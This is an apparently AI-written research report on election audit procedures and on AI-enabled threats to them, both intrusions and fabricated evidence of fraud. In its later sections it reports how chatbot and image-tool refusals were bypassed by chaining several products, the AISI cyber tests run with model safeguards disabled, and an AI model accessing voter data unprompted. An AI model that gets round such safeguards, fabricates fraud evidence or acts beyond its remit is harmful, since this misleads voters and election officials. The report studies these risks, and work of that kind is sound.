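# Can Auditable Election Procedures Withstand AI-Generated Allegations of Fraud?

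## How an election result is proved and how it is challenged

An election result is a claim about how a large number of people voted in secret. Officials support the claim with records: voter lists, marked ballots, printouts from counting machines, logs of who held the ballots and when, and signed totals. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help an attacker change votes, voter lists or totals. It can also help someone produce a convincing video, document or analysis of fraud that never took place. How well officials can answer either threat depends on the records, and therefore on the ordinary procedures that create them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where local offices run elections under state law and the details vary by place.

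### The records one ballot leaves

For a voter who marks a paper ballot at a polling place, the first record is the registration, an entry in a database that should also log every change. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) recommends that officials scrutinise the database and the log before the election. Workers also record how many blank ballots came from the printer and when, and they note the serial number and condition of each voting machine as it leaves storage (Votebeat, *All about the ‘chain of custody,’ the process that keeps elections secure*, 2026). In Michigan, the poll book, which lists the precinct's voters, also has the numbers of the machines and their seals, and poll workers check these against the equipment on the morning of the election.

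Before voting starts the scanner prints a "zero tape", which shows its counters at zero. The voter checks in, which adds an entry to the poll book, then marks the ballot and feeds it into the scanner for tabulation, the counting of votes. Some scanners save an image of each ballot and a text record of the votes they read on it, as Wilburn (2022) illustrated; a file that collects those readings is a cast vote record. When the polls close the machine prints a totals tape. (A mail voter leaves a return envelope, and in many places an application, instead of the check-in.)

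From check-in onward, records of voters are kept separate from records of ballots, because a secret ballot must not be traceable to the person who cast it. An election office therefore cannot show a voter the vote it counted, as a bank can show a customer every transaction. *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence* (Rivest, 2025) lists this contrast with online banking first among the reasons why voting is hard. Officials can still compare totals, a process they call reconciliation. Poll workers check that the number of voters who checked in matches the number of ballots cast, and that cast, spoiled and unused ballots add up to the number sent to the polling place. Then they seal the ballots in containers and sign the custody log, usually in pairs.

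Over the following days, officials conduct the canvass, in which they check and add up the results. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that advises election offices, prints a specimen summary in its *Guide to the Canvass*. In the specimen, 4,610 people took part and officials counted 4,568 ballots. The gap of 42 could look suspicious if someone posted it alone, but the form accounts for all of it: two people checked in and left without voting, and officials rejected 23 provisional ballots (those of voters whose eligibility was in doubt), 15 mail ballots and 2 ballots from military or overseas voters. The specimen also includes a machine error. One ballot jammed, so the unofficial results for a precinct showed 313 early ballots. The board's own sorting found 314, and the board ran the whole batch again.

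The same guide explains that after an election, officials mark in the registration database who took part, and that many states include people whose mail or provisional ballots were not counted. Anyone who compares these records with the number of ballots counted will therefore often find "extra" voters, even in a clean election.

Certification, the formal act by which officials declare results final, is usually the last step. In North Carolina, the members of each county board sign an "abstract" of the votes, and Protect Democracy's *2026 North Carolina Certification Guide* (2026) gives 24 November as the date for the state board to complete its canvass of the 3 November midterms. Arizona's counties had until 19 November, according to Protect Democracy's *Arizona Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). The EAC's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026) warns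 that every total is unofficial until certification, even one labelled "100% Precincts Reporting". Totals change in those weeks for legitimate reasons, as late mail and provisional ballots come in. A recount or lawsuit can still follow certification, and the paperwork then serves as proof in court.

### Software independence

A careful paper trail would be worth little if the count depended on software that nobody could check. Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, addressed this problem in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (2008), which he published alone after writing a 2006 draft with John Wack. Voting software is complex, and finding every error in a large program is either impossible or prohibitively expensive, so Rivest proposed to "verify the election results, not the voting system". A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software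 cannot cause an undetectable change in who won.

Rivest tests a voting system by asking whether someone who could secretly replace any of its software could change the winner without fear of detection. On a paperless touchscreen machine they could, because the software writes the only record of the votes. Hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner pass the test because people can count the paper by hand. They also pass a stricter test, which Rivest calls strong software independence: officials can correct the error from the ballots without holding the election again. Federal guidelines for voting equipment have since adopted the principle of software independence, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

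The definition of software independence describes what equipment makes possible, so a paper system meets it even if nobody ever looks at the paper. Electronic poll books can also undermine software independence. Rivest argues that if a poll book keeps no paper record of each check-in, officials must trust its software for the number of voters, and reconciliation then depends on software again.

Appel and Stark think the definition of software independence is too weak, because it ignores who has to detect an error. Their example is the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints the voter's choices on paper. When Bernhard and colleagues altered one vote on every printout in an experiment, only 7% of voters noticed. At that rate, if hacked devices tried to steal 5% of the votes in a contest, about 1 voter in 285 would complain and 4.65% of the votes would still be stolen. No official would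 void an election on those complaints, since the voters cannot prove what they touched on the screen. Rivest counts such a device as software-independent, assuming that enough voters check their printouts. Appel and Stark say a system should also be "contestable", meaning it can produce public evidence whenever a software fault has made the outcome wrong. And it should be "defensible", meaning it can produce convincing public evidence when the outcome is right, which is what an official facing a false allegation needs most.

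Countries differ in how much of this evidence they create. Most Americans vote on paper ballots, which scanners count. Germany counts paper ballots by hand at the polling station. As a safeguard, more than one person reads each vote, which the encyclopedia article *Election audit* makes a condition of any valid hand count. Brazil's machines fail Rivest's test because they keep no paper record of individual votes. India's machines print a slip for the voter to see.

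### Evidence-based elections

Stark and Wagner (2012), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, turned these ideas into a standard for officials, who should find the true winner and give the public convincing, affirmative evidence that they did. This standard moves the burden of proof from people who doubt the result to the election office.

One method of proving an election result has three parts, each of which covers a gap in the others. Software-independent voting equipment produces a paper record that hacked software cannot alter. A compliance audit checks that this record is complete and that officials kept it intact. Without that check the paper proves little, and *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) argues that a system with a doubtful paper trail can no more produce convincing evidence than a system with no trail. A risk-limiting audit then tests the reported winner against the paper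 by checking randomly chosen ballots by hand. If the reported outcome is wrong, this audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting it. In his 2025 talk, Rivest concluded that a foreign adversary, or even one of the candidates, could supply the voting software as long as officials audit the result.

He also said that such an audit does not establish the exact tally or whether the voters were eligible, and that it assumes a sound chain of custody. Answering an allegation about ineligible voters therefore requires other records.

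### Altering an election and fabricating an alteration

Someone who wants to alter an election has to tamper with the voter list, the ballots, the machines or the reported totals. Each kind of tampering leaves a mismatch that a check may catch. Extra ballots push the ballot count above the number of voters checked in on the poll book, and false machine totals disagree with the paper ballots. To change the winner, the attacker also has to shift enough votes in the contest and get past every check that officials run before certification.

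Locks, seals and audits don't prevent someone from fabricating evidence that an election result was altered. The fabricator is trying to persuade an audience and can work from mostly public material, such as vote totals, voter files and footage of counting rooms. The safeguards only affect what evidence officials will have when they respond.

After the 2020 presidential election, before generative AI was in wide use, Donald Trump's supporters made statistical arguments against Joe Biden's victory using official vote counts, without needing to examine ballots or machines. *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* (Eggers, Garro and Grimmer, 2021) examined the most widespread of these arguments. The best known, from an expert report in a Texas lawsuit, gave Biden a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of having won honestly. The report had tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton, the candidate four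 years earlier, had the same expected number of votes in a state. They did not, and there was no reason why they should. When Eggers and colleagues ran the same test on other elections since 1960, it flagged 1,488 of 1,498 combinations of state and year.

A subtler argument came from a YouTube video with over a million views. Let *X* be Trump's share in a precinct among people who ticked one box for a whole party, and *Y* his share among those who chose candidate by candidate. The video's maker, Shiva Ayyadurai, plotted *Y* − *X* against *X* for four Michigan counties, saw the line slope downwards, and concluded that machines had moved votes to Biden. But the slope of that line is

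Cov(*Y* − *X*, *X*) / Var(*X*) = Cov(*Y*, *X*) / Var(*X*) − 1,

which is the ordinary slope of *Y* on *X*, minus one. If *X* and *Y* are two noisy measures of the same thing, support for Trump, the ordinary slope falls below one and the plotted line must go down in an honest count. Eggers and colleagues found an ordinary slope below one in 32 of 35 Alabama counties in 2008, an election in which nobody suspected fraud. The rebuttal is complete, but it takes some algebra and a second dataset, and the video needed only a chart.

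### What it means to withstand an allegation

People who say that an election "held up" may mean that the right winner took office, that officials can prove the result to a fair-minded sceptic, or that the losing side believes it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *De-Weaponizing and Standardizing the Post-Election Audit* (2022) treats accurate counting and the losing party's respect for the result as separate measures of success, and officials' ability to prove the result should be a third.

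After the 2020 election, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, maintained that a full hand count and a machine recount had proved the reported result accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, disagrees because he sees no evidence that the reported outcome was right. He doesn't side with Trump either, because he sees no evidence that it was wrong. On that view, the right person may well have won Georgia, but the state failed to prove it.

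Voters can also doubt a result that has been proved correct. *Election Audits* (2023) calls an election trustworthy if an impartial observer would judge that it found the correct winners, but reports that research has not yet produced strong evidence that audits raise voter confidence. Rivest lists losing candidates among the people an audit is for. Their voters are harder to convince because, according to the MIT Election Lab, the strongest influence on confidence is whether one's own candidate won. In a December 2020 survey that Eggers and colleagues cite, over 75% of Republican voters found merit in claims of millions of fraudulent ballots, manipulated machines and votes cast in the names of the dead.

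### The base rate of proven fraud

How much weight a new allegation deserves depends partly on how often earlier ones proved true. Eggers and colleagues examined statistical claims of fraud in the 2020 election and found none "even remotely convincing". Grimmer and a co-author later reached the same conclusion about every claim of Trump's that they evaluated, in an 85-page review whose abstract Olson reprinted.

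Vote counts can be checked directly, which provides stronger evidence than failed accusations do. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) collects the available audits from 856 local jurisdictions in 27 states. Together, the audits shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%, which *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) puts at less than a thirtieth of the margin in Georgia, the closest state. This figure measures only counting errors, so it cannot show whether ineligible people voted. It also depends on the reliability of the paper records that the auditors recounted, which is where Stark's objection applies. Free Speech For People, a campaign group that argues the machines are vulnerable to hacking, accepts in *New report finds post-election audits in most swing states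 provide scant evidence* that no verified attack has changed an American vote count.

Votes by noncitizens are the best-documented kind of illegal voting because states have searched so hard for them. Michigan found 16 credible cases among 5.7 million votes in 2024 (Parks, 2025, *Despite grand claims, a new report shows noncitizen voting hasn’t materialized*). Georgia's officials count about 139 such votes out of 32 million since 1992 (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026, *Fact-checking the Trump administration’s count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls*). Supporters of stricter rules report numbers of the same order of magnitude. *Election Fraud Convictions Offer Real-World Test of SAVE Act’s Potential Impact* (Lucas, 2026) bases its argument for mandatory proof of citizenship on hundreds of documented registrations and dozens of votes. All these figures are minimums because they exclude undetected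 fraud, and a few dozen votes could decide a very close local race.

The first announcements of such totals have been unreliable. Sherman and Jacobson note that Florida began in 2012 with a list of about 180,000 possible noncitizens and ended with 85. Iowa's estimate fell from more than 2,100 to 277, of whom 35 had cast ballots that counted in 2024. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that 250,000 noncitizens were on the rolls of four states, but in its letters to those states it described a "preliminary review", and it did not say how many of the 250,000 had voted.

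Videos become weaker evidence of fraud when they are easy to fabricate, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud changes the winner in one contest in a thousand, and that a damning video surfaces in 90% of those contests and in 1% of honest ones. A video then raises the chance of decisive fraud from 0.1% to about 8%, enough to justify an investigation. If AI tools make such videos so easy to produce that one surfaces in 20% of honest contests, the same video raises the chance to less than half a percent. Genuine recordings of fraud also become weaker evidence, so an honest witness needs the poll books, seals and ballots as much as the officials do.

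## Using AI to interfere with voting or counting

The low rate of proven fraud was recorded when breaking into a well-defended computer system took skilled people a lot of time. AI models can now do much of that work, so past elections are only a partial guide to future ones.

### What current models can do to a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this ability by having models attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest test so far, in which models had to take control of a protected part of a network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11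 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. As recently as April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier test, on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI was responding to intrusions, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Someone using the public version of these models would have to get past the safeguards. An attacker might avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights, since users can strip out its safeguards. AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones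 on cyber tasks in 2025. The gap was smaller in later tests, but AISI did not assume that these models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

An election is also a different target from a single company. Officials generally keep voting machines and tabulators off the internet, so an attacker who controls an office network does not automatically control the count. Staff still carry files from office computers to the machines, however, so an attack could reach them that way. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a news tracker, counts more than 10,000 separate jurisdictions that run American elections. Real networks also have defenders. *Voter Registration Database Protections Are Resilient* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, cites a survey in which all states reported having dedicated security teams and regular backups of their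 voter databases.

Some differences may favor the attacker. Castro (2026), in *How secure are the 2026 midterms?*, quotes Therese Pearce Laanela, an election specialist, on how poorer communities struggle to recruit experts. A small county with no security staff could well be an easier target than AISI's simulated company. Federal help also became less dependable before the midterms. Mannix (2026), in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, reported officials' doubts about the agency that helps protect their systems, and Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, described what some states were doing instead.

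### Voter registration databases

AISI's results probably apply most directly to registration databases, because election offices have to update these databases constantly over a network. An attacker who got in could delete voters, assign them to the wrong polling place or redirect their mail ballots. AI would make it easier to get in and to exploit personal details stolen in an earlier breach.

Paper ballots would not reveal any of this. A voter whom poll workers turn away is counted in neither the check-ins nor the ballots, so the two totals still match when officials reconcile them. The evidence is in the database's change log, the backups and voters' complaints. The Brennan Center points out that mail-ballot requests and early voting test the data before election day, which gives officials time to restore a clean copy. On election day, a voter missing from the list can cast a provisional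 ballot, which officials count during the canvass if they confirm that the voter was eligible. Officials can therefore repair most of the damage before certification, but they cannot recover the votes of people who gave up and went home.

Hackers broke into voter registration databases long before today's AI models existed. In 2016 they got into the Illinois system and may have taken personal information on nearly 200,000 voters. The state election board's lawyer said the hackers had not erased or modified any voter's file (Dissent, 2016, *Illinois, Arizona election officials report voter registration database intrusions*). The state still had to shut down its registration system for ten days (Fortune, 2016).

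The Illinois case helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. In July 2026 the White House released a Department of Homeland Security report that counted confirmed compromises of registration systems in at least 20 states over a decade, according to Prokerala's *US warns voter databases vulnerable to cyber attacks* (2026). Two months earlier, the Brennan Center had written that there was no evidence of anyone corrupting these databases in any past election. Both claims can be true, because Illinois counts as a compromise even though, by the board's account, its rolls remained intact.

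### Messages about when and how to vote

AI can be used to discourage people from voting without breaking into election systems. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to stay at home and save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call and said he did so to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary comfortably on write-in votes, so the call didn't change the outcome, but no one can tell from the totals how many people it kept at home.

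AI makes such impersonation easy enough to aim at one neighbourhood, in its own language. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes a Spanish voice message, supposedly from a county election office, that warns of questioning at the polls, and a synthetic clip of violence outside a polling place. Both scenarios are predictions, and the article does not measure how many voters such messages would deter. Its argument about local targets is still plausible, because a false notice about one district's polling hours may affect a close race there without attracting national attention.

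When a false message persuades someone not to vote, the ballots and poll books contain no trace of it. Officials depend on recipients to report the message, and they can repair the harm only while the polls are open, by reaching the same people with a correction or persuading a court to extend voting hours. Someone could also imitate a senior official's voice to give election staff false instructions. A routine rule, such as calling back on a known number before acting, protects the office even if nobody recognises the fake.

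### Voting devices and tabulators

AI could help someone write malicious software for the touchscreen machines that print voters' choices, but they would still have to install it on machines that officials keep offline and store under seal. If they succeeded, the software could print the wrong choices or make the machines fail, causing longer queues that lead some voters to leave. If the machines fail, officials can switch to hand-marked ballots the same day. Misprints are harder to correct because most voters don't notice them, and an audit of the printouts would only confirm the wrong choices.

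An attack of this kind would at first look like an ordinary problem with voting equipment. Before the 2026 midterms, Dolly Parton's sister said that a machine had switched her vote, and officials found no evidence that it had. *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (Nissenbaum, 2026) lists poorly calibrated touchscreens and user error among the usual causes of such complaints. Officials have reason to discount these complaints, which occur in every election, but discounting them would also delay the discovery of a genuine fault.

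Voting equipment can also reveal how people voted without changing any votes. According to PBS News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in U.S. elections* (2026), Georgia entered the midterms with a vulnerability that threatens ballot secrecy, and security advocates criticised state officials for not fixing it first. An audit of vote totals would not detect someone exploiting such a flaw, and officials cannot make an exposed vote secret again.

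Tabulators are a more tempting target because one machine may count thousands of ballots, but paper ballots also protect best against this kind of attack. AI would give attackers much the same help as with touchscreens, and a successful attack would produce false totals and perhaps a false winner. Officials can correct the result from the ballots without any voter having to notice a problem or come back, provided that the ballots are intact and someone checks them before certification.

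### Websites that report results

AI might help someone break into an election-night results website, flood it with traffic or build a convincing copy. These websites show unofficial totals, so altering one would change no votes. The signed totals and machine tapes in each polling place would show that the altered figures were false, and staff could correct the site within hours. Until then, the public would see the wrong winner, and the correction would look like a reversal.

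In May 2014, attackers planted software in the network of Ukraine's election commission that would have shown a far-right candidate winning the presidency. Staff removed it less than an hour before results were due, but Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway.

On the day of the 2026 midterms, one American state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its drop-box locator (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). A week earlier, *Hackers Targeting US Federal Election Commission* (Clark, 2026) reported that hackers had disrupted the commission's systems. The commission regulates campaign money and does not count votes, but a headline about a hacked "election commission" could easily suggest that it does.

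### Mass challenges to registrations

Activists have also used software to remove voters through legal channels. Most states let voters challenge the eligibility of other voters, as Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026) explains. Researching each challenge used to take work, which limited how many people filed. Rick Richards, a Georgia doctor, created EagleAI to remove that limit. The program (pronounced "eagle eye") mainly compares lists, according to OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024).

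The program collects voter rolls, address changes and property records, flags registrations that look suspicious, and lets users file challenges in bulk. *ELLY and Psephos* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that opposes the practice, describes how Richards and his son turned the program into two successors, ELLY for counties and activists and Psephos for states.

ELLY can confuse voters who share a name because it has no access to driver's licence numbers, full birth dates or Social Security numbers. Groves (2026), in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*, reported a test by Anne Dover, the elections director of Cherokee County, Georgia. The program flagged her spouse as a possible double voter and a board member's living wife as possibly dead. Dover also checked 50 voters whom it had placed at nonresidential addresses, and found that wrong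 too. Richards acknowledged the false positives but said that ELLY only "surfaces discrepancies" and that officials decide what to do about them.

Officials have mostly decided not to act on voter challenges. The Brennan Center counted at least 185,232 challenges in 2024 in the places it studied and found that officials had clearly accepted about 3% of them, according to Kiowa County Press' *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections*. Cobb County, Georgia, dismissed 2,472 EagleAI-based challenges in one meeting, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2024). In an earlier count of about 100,000 Georgia challenges, ProPublica found that six people had filed some 89,000 of them. About 11,100 challenges succeeded, a much higher rate than in the Brennan Center's count. At least 2,350 of the voters successfully challenged lost their registrations,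 and most of the others were given a "challenged" status that can force a person to vote provisionally.

So a low acceptance rate can still mean thousands of affected voters, some of them eligible. In Waterford Township, Michigan, a clerk cancelled more than 1,000 registrations, including an active-duty military officer's, after one resident challenged them. Protect Democracy's *Unraveling the rise of mass voter challenges* (2024) says most of these voters had given no legal ground for removal, and most got their registrations back after national reporting. The Brennan Center also found eligible voters who learned of their removal only after the deadline to register again. It was too late to restore their registrations by election day, and they had no ballots to audit. The scale of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. *A Systematic Review of the 109,119 Voter Registration Drops in Ohio* examined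 removals in the 90 days when federal law bars systematic purges, and could not confirm whether mass challenges had caused any of them.

During the midterm count in November 2026, a Republican member of the election board in Forsyth County, Georgia, used information from the tool ELLY to contest dozens of ballots and said four voters were dead. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026) found in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* that all four were alive, and the board rejected the challenge. Newer AI models could take over the work that volunteers still do, such as writing each challenge and attaching documents. Election offices would then have far more to read before the same deadlines.

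### The record from 2024 to 2026

America 2.0 reported on the morning of 3 November 2026 that nobody had shown that any vote had been altered. Most midterm votes had not yet been counted, so this provides little evidence about the midterms themselves. DiMolfetta reported failed hacking attempts that night, when analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude reportedly accessed voter data in Georgia without a human prompting it to, and officials said there had been no foul play (Scripps News, *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia*, 2026). Accessing data does not by itself change it, and states make some voter information public by law.

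These accounts and the New Hampshire case show that people have used AI to impersonate a president to voters, and that clerks have removed eligible voters after mass challenges. None of the accounts describes a confirmed case of someone using AI to break into an election system and change a vote or a registration. The absence of a confirmed intrusion is only moderate evidence that there were none, because election offices may not discover a breach for months, and even then the traces may not show whether a person or a model carried it out.

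### Whether manipulation is the greater danger

The best argument for worrying more about manipulation than about fabricated evidence is that a ballot audit can correct a wrong count but can't restore votes that people were prevented from casting. Suppose an attacker in a state with 5 million voters deletes 150,000 registrations in areas where 80% of people support candidate A and the rest support B (these numbers are invented). If 70% of the deleted voters cast provisional ballots that count, the other 45,000 lose their votes. A loses 36,000 votes and B loses 9,000, which moves the margin by 27,000 votes, or 0.54 percentage points, about twice the margin in Georgia in 2020. If A would otherwise have won by less than that, B wins, and a perfect audit would correctly confirm that B received more of the votes cast.

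AI strengthens this argument because attackers' abilities are growing faster than most election offices can improve their defences. In AISI's tests, models progressed from attacking a weakly defended network to attacking a hardened one between April and December 2026. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an election has an easier task, because disabling the poll books in a few well-chosen places on election morning doesn't require control over the count.

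The first reply is that officials would notice an attack as large as the one in the example. It would delete the registrations of 150,000 people concentrated in the same areas. Some of them would try to vote early or request a mail ballot, so officials would have complaints within days and could restore the backup. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to delete far fewer registrations, which could change the outcome only of a very close contest. To change the count itself, an attacker would have to get malicious software onto offline machines, probably in several counties, and hope that nobody compared the totals with the paper records.

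That reply is convincing about vote totals and about large, early deletions, but less so about an attack on election morning or one aimed at a local race that a few dozen votes will decide. In those cases, officials may know exactly what happened and still have no remedy short of a new election. Backups and enough printed provisional ballots are inexpensive and matter more against this threat than any audit does.

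Still, people who only want to discredit a result don't need to break into anything, because they can point to real disruptions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that equipment problems in New York and Florida on the day of the midterms prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

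## Using AI to fabricate evidence of fraud

Fabricated evidence is any image, video, recording, document or analysis made, with or without AI, to show fraud that did not occur. People can fabricate evidence at any time, without waiting for a real fault at a polling place to exploit. Image generators and chatbots have made convincing fabrications much easier to make, but false claims of fraud were already plentiful, so it isn't obvious how much difference AI makes.

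### What people fabricate

The most familiar fabrication is a scene of someone tampering with ballots. On 5 June 2026, as Donald Trump amplified unsubstantiated claims of a rigged California primary, social media users shared an image of a blue-haired person in black holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box. *Image of a blue-haired person does not show 'California voter' committing fraud* (Tuquero, 2026) established that the image was AI-generated and found no sign of a real incident behind it. The image alone shows nothing illegal, because California lets voters choose someone else to return their ballots. The allegation of fraud came from the captions, one of which placed the ballot box in Glendale, while others said that the "California voter" identified as many different people. Fabricators can also stage a scene with props, as in a 2024 video that supposedly showed someone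 tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania.

In a confession, a supposed poll worker or voting-machine technician can explain what footage can't show, such as who ordered the fraud, how long it went on and why nobody noticed. In October 2026, a video used this format against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, with a supposed former student speaking directly to the camera. Another video, aimed at Sherrod Brown in Ohio, imitated a newscast and used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's. Akbik said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

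Both videos probably came from Russia. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, linked them to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had targeted Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. The accounts that shared the new videos had also shared the network's earlier ones, which is good evidence of who distributed the videos but weaker evidence of who made them. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated or altered both, though he called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". Neither video alleged ballot fraud, but the same format could be used for a false confession by an election worker, and a real employee's name would make it harder to dismiss quickly.

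Unlike the makers of the fake newscast, Iranian operatives got real news outlets to publish their false stories. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that they had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories, which they placed in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Linvill's view that the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Ahmed doesn't mention any stories about American ballots. But a false report of fraud in a real local newspaper would be harder to answer than an anonymous clip, since readers and other journalists would have a reason to trust it.

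AI tools are well suited to forging official documents, such as a memo in which a federal agency admits to a cover-up. These documents are mostly text, with no faces or hands that might look wrong, and few readers know what a real one looks like. However, the supposed author can deny them within hours. The denial is less convincing if the audience distrusts the agency or if the agency has itself made false claims about elections.

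A statistical analysis can be wrong even when all its data are accurate. The Michigan chart that supposedly showed machines moving votes to Biden used official totals, but the reasoning based on them was wrong. Lead Stories' *Texas Primaries Did NOT Show Voter ID Numbers, Ballots Vanishing and Reappearing* (2026) examined a more recent case, in which a group called Unite4Freedom compared voter records that the Texas Secretary of State had released at different times. People cited the changes as proof that voter ID numbers and ballots had vanished and reappeared. But an entry in a voter file is not a ballot, and entries change for ordinary reasons such as a move or a correction. People can make this mistake without AI, but a current model could run the same comparison for every county in a state and write each one up as an expert report. A watermark would not help, because the fault is in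 the interpretation, and rebutting it takes someone who knows how the state maintains its files.

### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether popular AI tools would help people fabricate evidence of election fraud. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Ahmed, who also worked on the study, wrote a separate account.

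The study first tested how six chatbots responded to false claims in text. Researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, using the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers. They made false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six chatbots rejected every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing. This surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to agree with their users. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism and then presented facts that contradicted the claim.

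The responses' supporting facts were less reliable than their overall conclusions, and half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. According to Norden, many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A suspicious reader who catches such an error has a reason to ignore the rest of the answer.

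The chatbots could also draw on years of published rebuttals, which don't exist for a claim invented on election night. Norden worries less about this than one might expect because the same themes return every election: untrustworthy mail ballots, workers stuffing ballot boxes, and ballots that turn up after the polls close. He is probably right that a chatbot can recognise these themes, but knowing that drop-box fraud is rare doesn't settle whether a particular video of a drop box is genuine.

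The researchers then tried to fabricate evidence, and every chatbot they asked gave advice on making it convincing. To test whether someone could do this in bulk, they asked for 100 prompts that would work in any image or video tool. Most chatbots refused on the grounds that this would help spread disinformation. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all 100, with a warning that some could lead to civil unrest but also a statement that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities.

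Every media tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. These included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for, which made the fakes more persuasive.

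Refusals were often easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT declined to forge a memo from the Department of Homeland Security and instead offered a watermarked one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster version of ChatGPT then removed the watermark and restored the real department's name. Runway's video tool produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back. Each company's safeguard may have worked roughly as designed, but someone fabricating evidence can use several products and needs only one of them to comply at each step.

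Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. Some credited fake images to real photographers or linked them to events in the news. A voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture could therefore get a sound explanation of why the alleged fraud is unlikely, along with false assurance that the picture is real.

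The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Fabrication had become easier with two other tools. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark. The remaining tools had changed little, so the title's "more willing than ever" fits two of the six.

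Journalists who tried the tools got inconsistent results. *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) describes asking Gemini and ChatGPT for a security-camera image of someone emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. Gemini refused. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, as OpenAI had said it would, but made it realistic when Pearl asked. A CNET reporter who had made the same kind of follow-up request was refused. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, had told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image". That aim is sensible because a cartoon can make a political point without passing for evidence, but the safeguard fails if a second request can undo it even some of the time.

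Ahmed and Norden describe the media tests mainly through examples, so it is hard to say how often each tool complied. In early 2024, before the previous presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tried 40 prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The full report (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) gives 65% for Midjourney, whose own rules prohibited such images. If refusals were independent, someone who tried one prompt on four tools that each complied 41% of the time would get at least one usable image in 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%, of attempts. The true figure is lower because tools tend to refuse the same prompts, but rewording and retrying raise it.

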